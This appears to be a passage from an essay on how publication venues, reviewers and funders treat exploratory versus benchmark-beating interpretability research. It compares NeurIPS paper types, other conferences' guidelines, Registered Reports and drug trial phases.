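Of these types, Use-Inspired has the most explicit baseline requirement, which suits claims that a method is useful as a tool. Most descriptive findings about networks would probably fit under General. The post that introduced the types (NeurIPS, 2026) gives the "lottery ticket hypothesis" as an example of a General paper. That paper reports experiments on how well small parts of a network can be trained on their own.

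Concept & Feasibility resembles a limited exemption for young ideas. One example in the post is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for image recognition. The paper tested the design mainly on handwritten digits and compared its stage of development to that of recurrent networks some years earlier. It also reported that capsule networks beat a baseline, making fewer errors than an ordinary convolutional network. Nine years later they have not replaced the standard designs, so an early win on an easy task can be as misleading as an early loss.

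The Negative Results type could help with the shortage of published failures, but only in prominent cases, because the failure has to contradict something many people believe. The SAE tests of 2025 might have qualified, but a two-month exploration of a model that found nothing interesting would not.

Other venues place more weight on comparisons. AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, asked its 2026 reviewers whether a paper's experiments include appropriate baselines and comparisons with the state of the art. AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, gives "strong theoretical insights or well-supported empirical improvements" as examples of significant contributions. A reviewer who took these examples literally could undervalue a finding about what a network has learned, since it is neither a theorem nor an improvement. By contrast, the guidelines for the ACL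 conferences on language processing warn reviewers against rejecting a paper just because it does not beat the state of the art. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, mainly asks whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested.

None of these rules requires all interpretability work to beat rival methods to earn credit. Reviewers can still apply a stricter standard than the written one, and authors who expect them to may avoid exploratory projects. The effect of the new NeurIPS types will be easier to judge if the conference publishes acceptance rates for each.

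### Whether the incentives favour exploration

Orgad and colleagues think the incentives in interpretability are too weak, not too strict. They say papers can be accepted for the novelty of their methods alone, without demonstrating any application, and that reviewers may even dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They add that new methods in the rest of machine learning have to improve on established benchmarks, while interpretability has no agreed signal of success.

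Their figures don't settle how strict reviewers are. At the 2025 workshop, 21.8% of submissions drew at least one complaint about actionability. If three independent reviewers read each paper, a single reviewer would have complained about only 8% or so, which is a low rate for a workshop devoted to practical use. Most of the papers may not have deserved a complaint, since their authors had chosen a workshop on this subject. The figure also doesn't show how many papers were rejected, or how reviewers at ordinary conferences behave.

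The DeepMind team also thinks the field has too much curiosity-driven work, but says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people are trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Someone could check by classifying a random sample of recent papers by aim and by the comparisons they include. Until then, the claims that baselines are stifling exploration and that exploration is crowding out useful work both rest largely on impressions.

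Orgad's team accepts the case that *In Defense of Curiosity* makes for exploratory work. It also asks for some patience, because it thinks the field is too young for anyone to write off actionable interpretability. The team does not say how long a line of research may go without producing anything practical, so its disagreement with Bau may be smaller than it appears.

### How other sciences label exploratory work

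Biologists have had a similar argument about the use of "descriptive" as a criticism of papers and grant proposals. In a 2008 editorial, "Descriptive Science", the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang defended description as an essential part of science, especially when new technology opens up a subject, but recognised that researchers usually want to go on to explain what they have described.

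Some journals give exploratory work its own label. In 2017 the neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced Exploratory Reports, for studies that begin with an open question instead of a firm prediction. It had already introduced Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers know the results. With both formats, authors have less reason to present an unexpected pattern as one they had predicted.

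The better evidence of an effect concerns Registered Reports. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap may come from differences in the kinds of study, since many Registered Reports are replications. Even so, 96% is implausibly high for honest tests of uncertain ideas. The comparison suggests that publication rules can change which results reach readers, but it doesn't establish whether a separate label for exploration leads to more discoveries.

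Drug developers label trials by phase, and the requirements get stricter with each phase. A phase I trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Phase II looks for signs that it works, and phase III usually compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group of patients. Nobody rejects a drug in phase I for failing to beat the best treatment available. Developers also know from company and regulatory records that somewhat under one in ten drugs that enter phase I eventually reach the market. Interpretability researchers have no comparable estimate of how often their methods succeed.

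### Researchers, funders and reviewers

In the filter model, the savings come from work that people don't do. A reviewer who rejects a finished paper because its method lost to prompting recovers none of the money already spent on it. Rejection helps only if it leads researchers to choose other projects in future, and it may hide the result that funders need to decide which projects to stop. A research director or funder can save money more directly by declining to pay for the next stage.

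It also matters how many people apply the same rule. When DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority, other groups kept working on them, so a mistake by DeepMind would not have ended the research. If every major conference enforced the same rule, researchers would have few places to publish work on a method that started badly. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

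Funders could make the industrial-policy idea more precise by agreeing on terms at the start. For a new way of finding hidden behaviours, they might name a set of test models, the prompting tools it has to compete with, and a date two years away. Someone outside the team would run the comparison, since the team has an interest in the result. A method that lost could keep a small part of its funding if its performance had improved every six months, while one that had not improved would lose all of it. The team could change the task if it proved bad, but only before anyone had seen the results.

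Reviewers would instead check that a paper reports the comparisons its authors made, including those where their method lost, and states which comparisons are missing. A funder who reads that a method scored 60%, up from 40% a year earlier, while prompting scored 75%, can decide whether the method deserves another year of funding. If the authors had left out the prompting score to get the paper accepted, the funder would have to decide without knowing that the method still trailed prompting.
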